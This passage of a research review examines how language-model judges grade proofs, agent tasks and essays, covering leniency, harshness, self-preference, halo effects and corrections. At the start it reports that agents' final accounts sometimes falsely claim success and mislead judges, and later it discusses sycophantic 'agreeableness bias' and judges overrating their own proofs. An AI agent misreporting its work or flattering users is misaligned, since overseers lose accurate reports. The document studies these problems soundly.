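Sun and colleagues attribute this to the judges relying on the agent's account, which may end with a false claim of success. Removing the written actions and reasoning changed 22.7 per cent of the verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed only 5 to 7 per cent. But removing the text also lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, so the agent's account helps the judges on balance. A more direct test would remove only the false claims of success.

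A few judges were strict instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly rejected 19 per cent of the successful attempts and wrongly accepted 13 per cent of the failures. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge, wrongly rejected 9 per cent of the successes and wrongly accepted 11 per cent of the failures. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted nearly every success, but also 54 per cent of the failures.

There is some evidence that making judges look for errors in a proof reduces leniency. Ma and colleagues had judges decide whether a proof was correct and identify its main errors before scoring it out of 7. This lowered o4-mini's offset from +0.76 to +0.32 and DeepSeek-R1's from +0.73 to +0.53. The offset of o3, already close to zero, became −0.10.

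### Missing standards

Besides finding flaws, a judge needs guidance on how many points to deduct for each one and how much credit to give an unfinished argument. Ma and colleagues used ProofBench to test the effect of providing this information. The set has 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, with three solutions to each problem, one each by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

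Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote a marking scheme for each problem, based on the reference solutions. The experts considered about 85 per cent of the schemes reasonable. They used the schemes as a guide, but also gave credit for valid approaches that a scheme did not mention. The table shows each judge's offset from the experts' grades, in points out of 7.

| Judge | Neither document | Reference solution only | Marking scheme only | Both |
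|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

All six judges are lenient without either document. The experts gave these proofs an average of about 2.4 points, so there is more room to score them too high than too low. GPT-4o would give the same proofs an average of about 5.

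The marking scheme reduces this leniency most, lowering the offset by an average of 1.5 points on its own, compared with 0.4 for the reference solution. Surprisingly, adding the reference solution to the scheme raises every judge's offset by 0.3 to 0.8 points. Only o3 has a smaller mean absolute error with both documents than with the scheme alone. The offset may rise because judges give a proof credit for resembling the reference solution, but the experiment does not test this.

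A standard helps some judges more than others. GPT-4o still has an offset of +1.82 when given both documents, and Llama 3.1 70B, which Ma and colleagues tested separately, has an offset of +3.16.

#### Weak proofs gain the most

Without the documents, o3 gave weak proofs higher scores and strong proofs lower ones. It scored proofs worth 0 to 2 points 1.7 points too high on average, apparently measured against its own scores with the documents, and proofs worth 5 to 7 points 0.8 points lower. This compresses the range of scores and raises the overall average, because most of the proofs are weak.

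The effect is larger when nearly all the work is poor. In a further test, two small models attempted 36 of the problems. About 70 per cent of their proofs earned no points, and the average human grade was about 0.85. GPT-4o, grading with neither document, had a mean absolute error of 3.9 points. A grader can undermark these proofs by at most about 0.85 points on average, so most of that error must come from leniency.

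#### A strict prompt

Ma and colleagues also gave judges both documents and varied the instructions. The normal prompt allowed credit for valid alternatives to the marking scheme. The strict prompt required the judge to follow the scheme literally and penalise any deviation. Tau here measures how well the judge orders the three solutions to each problem, averaged over problems.

| Judge | Offset, normal prompt | Offset, strict prompt | Tau, normal prompt | Tau, strict prompt |
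|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.01 | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.63 | +0.32 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The strict prompt lowered all three offsets by 0.3 to 0.4 points. This made o4-mini and Gemini more accurate but made o3 too harsh. The prompt halved Gemini's leniency, but tau fell for all three models, meaning they became slightly worse at ranking proofs. The decline is small given that o3's tau varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of about 0.02.

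Gemini's results also show that offset and ranking quality are separate properties. With the marking scheme alone, Gemini has an offset of +0.15 and a tau of 0.49. Adding the reference solution raises the offset to +0.63 but also raises tau to 0.53.

#### Choosing the best of 16 proofs

Ma and colleagues tested whether better scores lead to better choices by having o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025. Their final judge, ProofGrader, takes the median score from five runs of o3 with both documents. Human graders gave the proofs it chose an average of 4.14, compared with 4.62 for the best proofs available. The proofs chosen by an o3 judge that could only call proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48.

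Scoring out of 7 with neither document also gave clearly worse results than ProofGrader. The judge without documents must have scored some proofs too high relative to others, because a constant offset could not cause this difference.

#### Whose marking scheme

Part of the marking scheme's benefit comes from giving the judge the same scheme the human graders used. When Ma and colleagues had Gemini write new schemes using the same prompt, o3's offset rose from −0.01 to +0.22 and its mean absolute error rose from 0.96 to 1.16. When o3 wrote the schemes, its offset was only +0.02, but its error rose to 1.20. A different scheme can therefore make individual grades less accurate without making the judge lenient overall.

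On QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues found that changing the grading standard had little effect on how well a model's scores matched human scores. They had GPT-5.2 Pro grade with two rubrics for each problem. One assumed an expert's background knowledge, and the other penalised the use of advanced theorems that a student in the course would first have to derive. With the expert rubric, the correlation with human scores was 0.69 and the mean absolute error was 0.13 out of 1. With the course rubric, the figures were 0.67 and 0.14. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that more detailed instructions have diminishing returns.

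ProofBench compares judges with and without a marking scheme, while the QEDBench judge had a rubric for the problem in both conditions. QEDBench's human graders used only the expert rubric, so a judge that followed the course rubric perfectly could disagree with them more. But the graders often deducted points for advanced theorems anyway, and on those proofs the stricter course rubric should have brought the judge closer to them.

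The course rubric did lower scores overall, which a correlation does not measure. The judges' average fell from 0.957 to 0.926 for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs and from 0.883 to 0.866 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Both averages were still above the human ones, but the gap was smaller. Like the strict prompt on ProofBench, the rubric made the judges stricter but no better at telling good proofs from bad.

#### Standards that make judges harsh

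Incomplete reference answers can make a judge too harsh instead of too lenient. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judging 624 answers against references produced 5 lenient errors and 66 strict ones. Most of the strict errors occurred because the references left out acceptable answers.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found a similar imbalance when a language-model judge compared answers to legal questions with official answers. The judge failed 15 per cent of the answers that humans accepted and passed 3 per cent of those they rejected. Some of the answers it failed were accurate but less specific than the official ones.

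Some of the newest judges are also harsher than humans when they grade against set criteria. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol checked the responses of three AI assistants against a list of criteria. The average score it gave was 0.13 lower than the average based on the majority vote of three human annotators, but it ranked the assistants in the same order as each annotator did.

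Some judges are still lenient. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a judge that accepted 66 per cent of the responses to a multilingual multiple-choice test, while human reviewers accepted 38 per cent. The judge accepted 55 responses that chose an option the reviewer had marked wrong, as well as some that chose the right option but justified it badly.

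None of these four tests involves proofs. They also use different judges on different tasks, so they cannot show whether newer models are stricter than older ones.

### Problems the judge cannot solve

A judge that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell whether someone else has solved it. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with 160 questions written by finance professionals and a difficult part of MT-Bench. Experts graded 1,200 responses from language models. Without a correct reference answer, judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions that the judges could answer correctly themselves. Giving the judges an answer written by an expert largely removed the problem.

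The results on ProofBench are consistent with this. On problems where its own proof earned at most 2 points, o3 scored proofs 1.4 points too high on average when it had neither document. On problems where its own proof earned at least 5, it scored proofs 0.9 points higher with the documents than without them.

But problems that o3 cannot solve are probably hard for the other models too, so their proofs are likely to be weak. Since o3 overrates weak proofs in general, this comparison cannot show how much of the leniency arises because o3 cannot solve the problem. A better test would compare proofs with the same human grade on problems that o3 can and cannot solve.

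The ProofBench offsets also suggest that inability is not the main cause. If it were, showing the judge a correct solution should remove most of its leniency. DeepSeek-R1's offset fell only from +2.58 to +2.45 with the reference solution, but to +0.42 with the marking scheme. This is not conclusive, because a scheme also reveals the main steps of a solution, and a weak judge may fail to understand the reference.

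For questions with a single correct answer, giving the judge a reference answer often makes its grading much more accurate. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on correct and incorrect items) was 0.65 without help, 0.85 with relevant background knowledge and 0.92 with the reference answer. The 0.92 is partly a result of the study's design, since the correct answers repeated the reference and were easy to recognise. On summaries, where many versions are acceptable, a reference led the judge to find fault with correct sentences, although this was clear under only one of two scoring methods.

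Some judges remain lenient even with an answer key. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers to questions about solar cells, of which 20.4 per cent were correct. Without the key, judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters could not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With it, the smaller one, Qwen3-8B, still accepted 17 per cent of the wrong answers and rejected 7.3 per cent of the right ones. At those rates, it would mark 32 per cent of the answers correct.

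Being able to solve a problem does not guarantee good grading either. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the best proofs on QEDBench but was still a lenient judge. (Many of the flawed proofs that it passed may concern problems that it could not solve.)

### Polished presentation

A proof can look rigorous because of its notation and structure, even if a central step is false. To test whether this affects judges, Gonzalez and colleagues measured the density of LaTeX, the code used to typeset mathematics, in each proof. LaTeX density correlated with the grading of the two most lenient judges, Qwen 2.5 Max (0.169) and Llama 4 Maverick (0.157), but not with that of GPT-5.2 Pro.

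Both correlations are weak, though unlikely to be due to chance. Each accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variance, so formatting cannot explain most of the differences in these judges' grading. Better proofs might contain more formulas, which would produce a correlation even if the judges ignored formatting. This explanation seems less likely because GPT-5.2 Pro, which agrees more closely with the human graders, does not show the correlation.

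The scoring scale does not seem to cause the leniency either. The judges were just as lenient when Gonzalez and colleagues told them to give only a pass or a fail.

Ma and colleagues looked for similar problems by reading the 20 proofs whose o3 scores with and without the documents differed most, always by at least four points. Of these, 80 per cent were presented in a sophisticated way but had a fundamental logical error. One was a solution to a problem from the 2022 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. Without the documents, o3 called the proof essentially correct and gave it 7 points. With them, o3 found that a key inequality failed for some values and gave the proof 1 point.

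These cases show that a judge can give full marks to a polished but false argument, though the polish may not have caused the mistake. Strong models may present most of their proofs well, including those that o3 graded correctly. To isolate the effect of polish, researchers would have to give a judge plain and polished versions of the same flawed argument.

Even with both documents, ProofGrader sometimes gives too much credit to a proof whose structure resembles the marking scheme, or treats a false claim as a missing justification. It also marks some proofs too low, for example by penalising a correct proof for an abandoned first attempt or deducting twice for the same flaw. It scored 10.8 per cent of the proofs more than a point too high and 12.2 per cent more than a point too low, so its offset is close to zero.

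### Proofs by the same model or company

A judge might also favour proofs written by the same model or by others from the same company. Ma and colleagues gave three judges both documents and calculated each judge's offset separately for each model that wrote the proofs.

| Judge | o3's proofs | Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs | DeepSeek-R1's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
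| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

Gemini overrated its own proofs by 1.42 points, but the other two judges also overrated them, so something in those proofs must have misled judges in general. DeepSeek-R1 was almost equally lenient towards its own proofs and Gemini's. The o3 judge was harshest towards its own proofs.

Comparing the three offsets where a model judges its own proofs with the other six gives a fairer estimate. Each judge and each author appears once in the first group and twice in the second, so general differences between judges and between authors cancel. The first group averages 0.68 points and the second 0.30, so the models gave their own proofs about 0.38 extra points out of 7 on average, far less than Gemini's +1.42 suggests. o3 contributes to this difference too, because it was less harsh towards its own proofs than expected from its general strictness.

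Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no such effect. In a regression that adjusts for each proof's human score and each judge's general strictness, judging a proof from its own model family changed a judge's score by between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ProofBench estimate of 0.38 out of 7 is about 0.055 on that scale, so the two results are closer than they first appear.

The remaining difference may come from how the two studies were designed. In ProofBench, the judges graded proofs written by the same model, while many of the QEDBench pairs match a judge with a different model from the same company, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The QEDBench proofs were also much better, which left judges less room to overrate them.

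A judge can overrate its own proof without recognising it, because a model that relies on a false lemma when writing a proof may also accept that lemma when grading the proof. This would also explain why the effect is stronger when a model grades its own proofs than when it grades those of another model from the same company, although neither study tests this explanation.

Two later studies found no sign of family preference on other tasks. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8 Flash checked whether answers included important information. GPT-5.6 Luna was stricter than Qwen on every model's answers, and the gap was largest for GPT-6 Luna, a model from its own family. GPT-5.6 Luna found 62 per cent of the important items in those answers, while Qwen found 82 per cent. This comparison has no human reference, so it cannot show whether GPT-5.6 Luna was too harsh or Qwen too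 lenient.

*SciGen-Verifier* (2026), which concerns scientific images, did use human labels. A judge agreed with human experts on 94.3 per cent of the outputs from its own model family and 94.8 per cent of the others. These similar rates do not rule out a preference for its own family, because the judge's errors could have been mostly lenient for that family and mostly harsh for the others.

### Training to please users

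Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. If people tend to prefer agreement to criticism, this training could make a model less likely to reject work. Jain and colleagues call the pattern they found "agreeableness bias", and Gonzalez and colleagues describe a "sycophancy trap" in which judges reward arguments that look authoritative.

The studies measure only the judges' behaviour, though both names suggest a cause. The first name refers to accepting most invalid work as well as most valid work, and the second to rewarding impressive structure even when the logic is wrong. Neither study compares the same model before and after training on human ratings, so the link to that training is a conjecture.

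The strict judges are evidence against a tendency to please as the complete explanation, since they include models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are also products for users. A fixed tendency to please is also hard to reconcile with the ProofBench results, where a marking scheme alone changed o3's offset from +0.92 to −0.38 without further training. A tendency to agree could still contribute to the original leniency if the scheme works by giving the judge specific reasons to deduct points.

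Training can make a judge less lenient, whatever caused the leniency. Sun and colleagues trained two judges on about 100,000 examples, first to judge accurately and then specifically to detect agents' false claims of success. The larger judge wrongly accepted 14 per cent of the failed attempts in their benchmark and wrongly rejected 15 per cent of the successful ones.

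## Essay grading, where some judges are lenient and others harsh

Essays usually have no reference solution, so graders score them against descriptions of quality. They give either one overall (holistic) score or separate scores for several traits. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) uses essay sets of both kinds. For one set of American school essays, two raters each gave an overall score from 1 to 6. For another, they scored ideas, organisation, style and conventions such as spelling.

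Organizers of large exams train raters on example essays and compare the raters' scores. In the Texas state exams, two people read every essay that goes to human graders, and an expert settles the score if the two differ by more than one point, according to the Texas Education Agency. Raters still differ, and in the first American set the two raters' scores had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.72.

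### Published thresholds

Exam organisations used software to score essays long before they had language models, so they already had rules for comparing automated scores with human ones. The most widely used come from David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer's 2012 paper *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, list three:

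- The quadratic weighted kappa or the correlation with human scores should be at least 0.70.
- The kappa should be less than 0.10 below the kappa between two human raters.
- The standardised mean difference should be smaller than 0.15 in either direction.

A correlation of 0.70 means that the automated scores account for about half the variance in the human ones. The standardised mean difference is the offset divided by a standard deviation, which makes it comparable across scales:

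$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{y} - \bar{x}}{s}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of either the human scores or both sets of scores pooled. The erratic judge from the table of 12 grades has an offset of 1 point, and the pooled standard deviation is 2.61, so the standardised mean difference is 0.38, more than twice the limit.

The Texas Education Agency applied the same limits to its automated scoring engine in 2024. Essay scoring has long included a separate check for systematic leniency or harshness, while many studies of language-model judges report only a correlation or a kappa.

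### Eighteen models on the same school essays

Early studies disagreed about whether language models mark essays generously. Kundu and Barbosa found ChatGPT stricter than human raters (*Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, 2024). Seßler and colleagues found that GPT models gave German school essays higher average ratings than teachers did on every criterion, while Llama 3 models' averages were close to the teachers' (*Can AI grade your essays?*, 2024). In the bioscience study that Times Higher Education reported, two versions of ChatGPT were more generous than the human markers in all but one case.

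Each of these studies tested only a few models. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, gave 18 open-weight models the same prompt, rubric and 1,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. On a scale of 1 to 6, the models' average offsets from the human scores ranged from −0.49 to +0.28, and 12 of the 18 models scored below the human raters on average. The table shows nine of the models.

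| Judge | Offset | Quadratic weighted kappa | Essays at least two points off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | +0.10 | 0.60 | 6.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.09 | 0.58 | 5.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | −0.14 | 0.50 | 9.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | +0.11 | 0.50 | 6.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.28 | 0.47 | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.04 | 0.47 | 8.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 | −0.43 | 0.39 | 12.5% |
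| gpt-oss-20b | −0.49 | 0.27 | 17.9% |

The two DeepSeek models agree with humans equally well by kappa, but only one is noticeably lenient. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 1.06 points, so a model's mean score can differ from the human mean by up to 0.16 points and still meet the limit on the standardised mean difference. Nine of the 18 models meet that limit, but none reaches a kappa of 0.70. The median kappa is 0.48 and the median rank correlation is 0.53, while the dataset's human raters have a kappa of 0.745 with one another.

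Some proprietary models may already match human raters. On the first 50 essays, Claude Fable 5.1 had a kappa of 0.75 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.73. Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent interval for Fable is wide (0.59 to 0.85) and overlaps with those of the best open-weight models.

All 18 models compressed the scale. Scores of 2, 3 or 4 made up 97 per cent of the models' scores, compared with 85 per cent of the human scores. Essays that humans scored 6 averaged 4.00 from the models, and essays that humans scored 1 averaged 2.15. Noise in the human scores explains part of this. If the reliability of a human score is 0.745, a second human would give those essays about 5.2 and 1.5 on average, so most of the models' compression is real. Kimi-K2.6 compressed the scale as much as the others, but its errors at the two ends cancelled, leaving almost no offset.

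Rangel and Davalos conclude that the way the models use the scale, rather than their capability, limits their agreement with humans. Their figures only partly support this. The median model's scores spread 0.62 times as widely as the human scores. With that spread, a correlation of 0.53 and no difference in mean score, quadratic kappa would be 0.47, close to the actual median. Stretching the scores to the full human spread would raise kappa only to 0.53. The larger problem is that the models and the raters disagree about which essays are better.

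### Short essays and long ones

Essay length accounts for much of that disagreement. In the same data, length had a rank correlation of 0.73 with human scores but a median of only 0.42 with the models' scores. The median model scored the shortest fifth of the essays (up to 234 words) 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth (478 words or more) 0.78 points too low.

This may be mostly the same compression, since the shortest essays are usually the ones with low human scores. The models' average score rises by 1.85 points between essays that humans scored 1 and those they scored 6, or 0.37 points per human point. The average human score rises by 2.19 points from the shortest fifth of essays to the longest, so compression alone would produce a rise of about 0.8 points in the models' scores. The actual rise is about 0.9 points.

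Length nevertheless predicts the human scores very well. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to work out how to convert word counts into scores. On the remaining essays, these length-based scores had a kappa of 0.69 with the human scores, higher than any of the 18 models achieved. The average score of the three best models had a kappa of 0.62 alone and 0.76 when combined with length.

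Longer essays may develop their arguments more fully, or the raters may simply reward length, so these figures do not show that length is a good criterion. If the raters are simply rewarding length, a judge that gives it less weight follows the rubric more closely but agrees less with the raters. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length to score essays when the result has serious consequences. Length rules also transfer poorly between assignments. On essays about car-free cities, adding a rule learned from six other topics lowered kappa from 0.70 to 0.63.

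Mathew and colleagues suggest a more specific explanation. They tested six GPT and Llama models, including GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout, and read essays on which model and human scores differed most. The models tended to overrate short, underdeveloped essays that addressed the question and to underrate long, well-developed ones with small spelling or grammar mistakes. Their feedback often mentioned those mistakes. A language checker found at least one mistake in every essay that humans gave full marks, so the human raters evidently tolerated some.

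Mathew and colleagues note that the available datasets cannot show whether humans are more tolerant of spelling mistakes. A direct test would give a judge the same essay with and without the mistakes.

Models can also be more sensitive to length than human graders are. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a study that tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays from three British universities. All three models gave higher marks to longer essays with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences, and these features affected their marks more than the human examiners'. This is compatible with the school essay result, where models also gave longer essays higher scores but the human raters' scores depended on length even more. One possible reason for the difference is that a short school essay is often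 unfinished, whereas university assignments usually have a word limit.

The university study found the same compression. On average, every model marked essays worth 75 out of 100 several points too low and essays worth 50 several points too high.

### Severity as a property of a rater

Educational researchers call a rater's general tendency to give low scores "severity". Severity matters to a student whose essay only one rater reads. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied the methods for studying human raters to 12 language models, with the hypotheses and main analyses fixed in advance.

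The models scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. ENEM essays receive 0 to 200 points, in steps of 40, for each of five competencies, for a total of up to 1,000. Every judge scored every essay three times. Sunkavalli estimated severity with a many-facet Rasch model, which describes the odds of receiving score *k* instead of the next lower score:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \alpha - \delta - \rho - \tau_k$$

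Here $\theta$ is the essay's quality, $\alpha$ the judge's severity, $\delta$ the competency's difficulty, $\rho$ an adjustment for the repetition and $\tau_k$ the difficulty of that step on the scale. A larger $\alpha$ lowers the odds of the higher score on every essay. Ranking the judges by their plain average scores gives the same order, so the severity ranking does not depend on this model.

Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge, with an offset of +30 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest, at −189. Their offsets differed by 219 points on the same essays, but their correlations with the human scores were similar, at 0.50 and 0.53. All 12 correlations lay between 0.47 and 0.56.

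The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, with no information about who graded them. The zero point is uncertain, so a judge with an offset of −50 may not be harsh by the standards of the official exam. The gap of 219 points, however, does not depend on the human scores.

Trained raters differ in severity much less than the judges do. Sunkavalli also had 11 of the judges score 1,400 American school essays, each of which two trained raters had scored. The two raters' averages differed by no more than 1 per cent of the score range, while those of the most and least severe judges differed by 15 to 33 per cent. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of raters exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation of severity was still 8 to 15 times as large among the judges.

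#### What repeated calls can improve

Running a judge several times makes its average score more stable. The formula for the reliability of a panel of *k* graders also applies to *k* calls to one judge, with the variance between its repeated scores of the same essay as the error variance. Nine of the 12 judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with one call, and the other three reached it with two. This measures only a judge's consistency with itself, because the calculation uses no human scores.

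Differences between essays and their topics made up 60 per cent of the variance in all the judges' scores. Differences in the judges' severity made up 17 per cent, and their differing reactions to particular essays or topics 15 per cent. The remaining 8 per cent came from variation between repeated calls, so even an unlimited number of calls would remove only about a fifth of the variance that does not come from the essays and their topics.

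With three calls per essay, on three of the four American sets, a second trained rater was closer to the first than any judge was. On the fourth, Qwen3-32B was slightly closer than the second rater, with a root mean squared error of 2.63 points compared with 2.74.

#### What 30 to 100 human scores can improve

A small set of human-scored essays, called anchor essays, is more useful than extra model calls. Sunkavalli used them to estimate each judge's offset and subtract it from the judge's other scores. On the Brazilian essays, this lowered the average root mean squared error from 191 points to 162 with 30 anchors and 160 with 100. The best correction tested reached 154, so 30 anchors gave about four fifths of its improvement.

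Most of the error remained, however, because subtracting an offset cannot change how a judge ranks the essays. At a pass mark of 600, essays that humans passed and Amazon's Nova Lite failed originally made up 56 per cent of the whole set. With 100 anchors this fell to 10 per cent, but essays that humans failed and Nova Lite passed now made up another 16 per cent.

### When the judge's version changes

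A developer may replace a model with a newer version while a school or benchmark is still using it. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays. Four pairs are successive versions in one product line, and the fifth pairs Llama 3.3 with Llama 4.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
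| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

All five shifts are larger than chance would explain, and they go in both directions. If a school marked one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with Sonnet 4.6, equally good essays would score 133 points lower in the second year, or 13 per cent of the scale. The models ran on a commercial platform, so changes to the platform's software may have contributed to the shifts.

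Sunkavalli predicted that severity would change while kappa stayed the same, but kappa also changed in four of the five pairs. Kappa can also change when severity barely does. In the study by Rangel and Davalos, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 had almost identical offsets, +0.10 and +0.11, but kappa fell from 0.60 to 0.50.

Scoring a fixed set of essays again after each change to the grader can reveal a shift in severity. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86 per cent of the time, while the 19-point shift required about 100 essays. This check compares only average scores, so it would miss a change like the one between the two GLM models. It is not always possible to keep using an old version. Sonnet 4, for example, became unavailable to Sunkavalli during the study.

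### The halo effect

When graders score several traits, their impression of one can affect their scores for the others. A fluent essay might get a high score for its argument because it reads well. ETS, an American testing organisation, describes this halo effect as generalising an impression of one characteristic to the whole essay. The effect can leave the total score correct but mislead the student about strengths and weaknesses.

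Good writers tend to do well on every trait, so correlated trait scores do not prove a halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore subtracted the scores that the Rasch model predicted and measured the correlation between the residuals. In the planned comparison, this correlation averaged 0.26 for the judges on the Brazilian essays and 0.15 for trained raters on American essays.

That comparison used different essays and traits for judges and humans. When Sunkavalli had judges score the same traits of the same American essays as the trained raters, the result reversed, and the median judge had a smaller halo than both raters. On one set of essays, the halo was 0.19 for the median judge and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two raters. On the other, it was 0.37 for the median judge and 0.53 and 0.59 for the raters.

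The halo measure also depends heavily on which raters are analysed together. The same human raters had values between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone, but between 0.36 and 0.59 when he included the judges. He considers it unresolved whether judges show more halo than people. There is better evidence that asking for each competency in a separate call reduces halo. This lowered the median from 0.31 to 0.16 among six inexpensive judges, although one of the six did not improve.

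### The same judge with another task or prompt

Leniency depends on the combination of judge, prompt and task. Sunkavalli's results show how much a single model's leniency can vary. The table gives offsets as percentages of the score range for the Brazilian essays and the four American sets.

| Judge | Brazil | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 7 | Set 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | −26.5 | −18.0 | −27.5 | −4.3 |
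| Nova 2 Lite | −2.3 | −9.3 | −4.4 | −27.8 | −5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −5.5 | −23.4 | −8.0 | −31.6 | −1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −13.7 | −42.3 | −26.7 | −31.9 | −24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −18.9 | −23.6 | −15.9 | −27.9 | −6.4 |

Llama 3.3 70B is lenient on the Brazilian essays and harsh on all four American sets. Sonnet 4.6 is the harshest judge of the Brazilian essays, but Haiku 4.5 is harsher than Sonnet on every American set. Language, essay type, scale and human raters all differ between the two countries, so the table cannot show which of them matters most.

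The rubric also affects how severely the judges grade. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score for the Brazilian essays instead of five, severity changed by up to 0.79 human standard deviations, with some judges becoming harsher and others more lenient. Rewording the rubric hardly changed the order of the judges by severity in Portuguese (Kendall's tau of 0.89 between the two orders) but changed it considerably in English (tau of 0.56).

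Even compression varies by task. Sunkavalli grouped the American essays by the first rater's score and compared the judges with the second rater, so that errors in the human scores would not create a false pattern. All 11 judges compressed the scale on sets 1 and 7. There was no such pattern on set 2, and on set 8, which consists of long stories, most judges exaggerated the differences between essays.

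*Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on the 43 essay questions of a mock CFA Level III exam, the last of three exams for investment professionals. GPT-4.1 and one certified human grader each scored all 989 answers. The human's scores were 5.6 points higher out of 100 on average, though the published averages for the 23 models give a difference of 5.2. The two graders gave identical scores on about 70 per cent of the answers. GPT-4.1's prompt may have contributed to the gap, because it told the model to be strict and allowed no partial credit beyond the marking scheme.

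Shetty and colleagues suggest two causes for the gap, the strict prompt and reference answers that were shorter than the models' answers. They did not try a milder prompt, and since there was only one human grader, that grader could also have been generous. The prompt could plausibly account for most of the gap. In the ProofBench experiment by Ma and colleagues, a strict prompt lowered three judges' scores by 4 to 5 per cent of the scale.

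The gap also varied between the graded models. The judge scored GPT-4.1's own answers 14.1 points below the human grader, the largest shortfall, but scored o4-mini's answers 3.3 points above. The two sets of averages still correlate at more than 0.9, partly because one model was very weak. But the human grader put Gemini 2.5 Pro first, with 83.2 points to o4-mini's 79.9, while the judge put o4-mini first, with 83.2 to Gemini's 75.2.

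## Correcting judge scores and reporting agreement

Researchers with human grades for some items can use them to correct the judge's scores for the rest. Each correction method assumes something about the judge's errors, and none fixes every kind of error.

### Subtracting a constant

Subtracting the offset assumes that the judge is wrong by the same amount everywhere. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested how much such a correction can help. They had five automated judges apply the grading criteria of several benchmarks, then moved all of a judge's grades up or down by a whole number of levels to find the shift that brought them closest to the human grades. Three of the judges were language models, and the other two were versions of Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted grade and writes no explanation.

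The judges' offsets were largest on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by students learning English, scored by trained raters from 1 to 5 on six traits. All five judges scored the essays lower than the raters did, with offsets of about −0.8 to −1.3 levels. Adding one level to every grade from one Jev version raised its share of exact matches with the human scores from 13.4 to 50.4 per cent, close to the human raters' 51.4 per cent match rate with each other.

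The shift did not remove the compression in the judges' grades. Their grades rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 levels for each one-level rise in the human grade, and adding a constant does not change that slope except where grades reach the end of the scale. After the shift, the judges' quadratic weighted kappas were 0.31 to 0.48, still below the raters' 0.50.

The right constant also depends on the material. Rao and Callison-Burch used the same wording to grade how engaging chatbot replies were in PersonaChat and Topical-Chat. Adding one level to the judges' grades raised exact matches with human grades from 17–27 per cent to 70–80 per cent on PersonaChat, but lowered them from 56–63 per cent to 35–47 per cent on Topical-Chat. The PersonaChat gain is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that gave every reply the top grade on the three-level scale would match about 63 per cent of the human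 grades.

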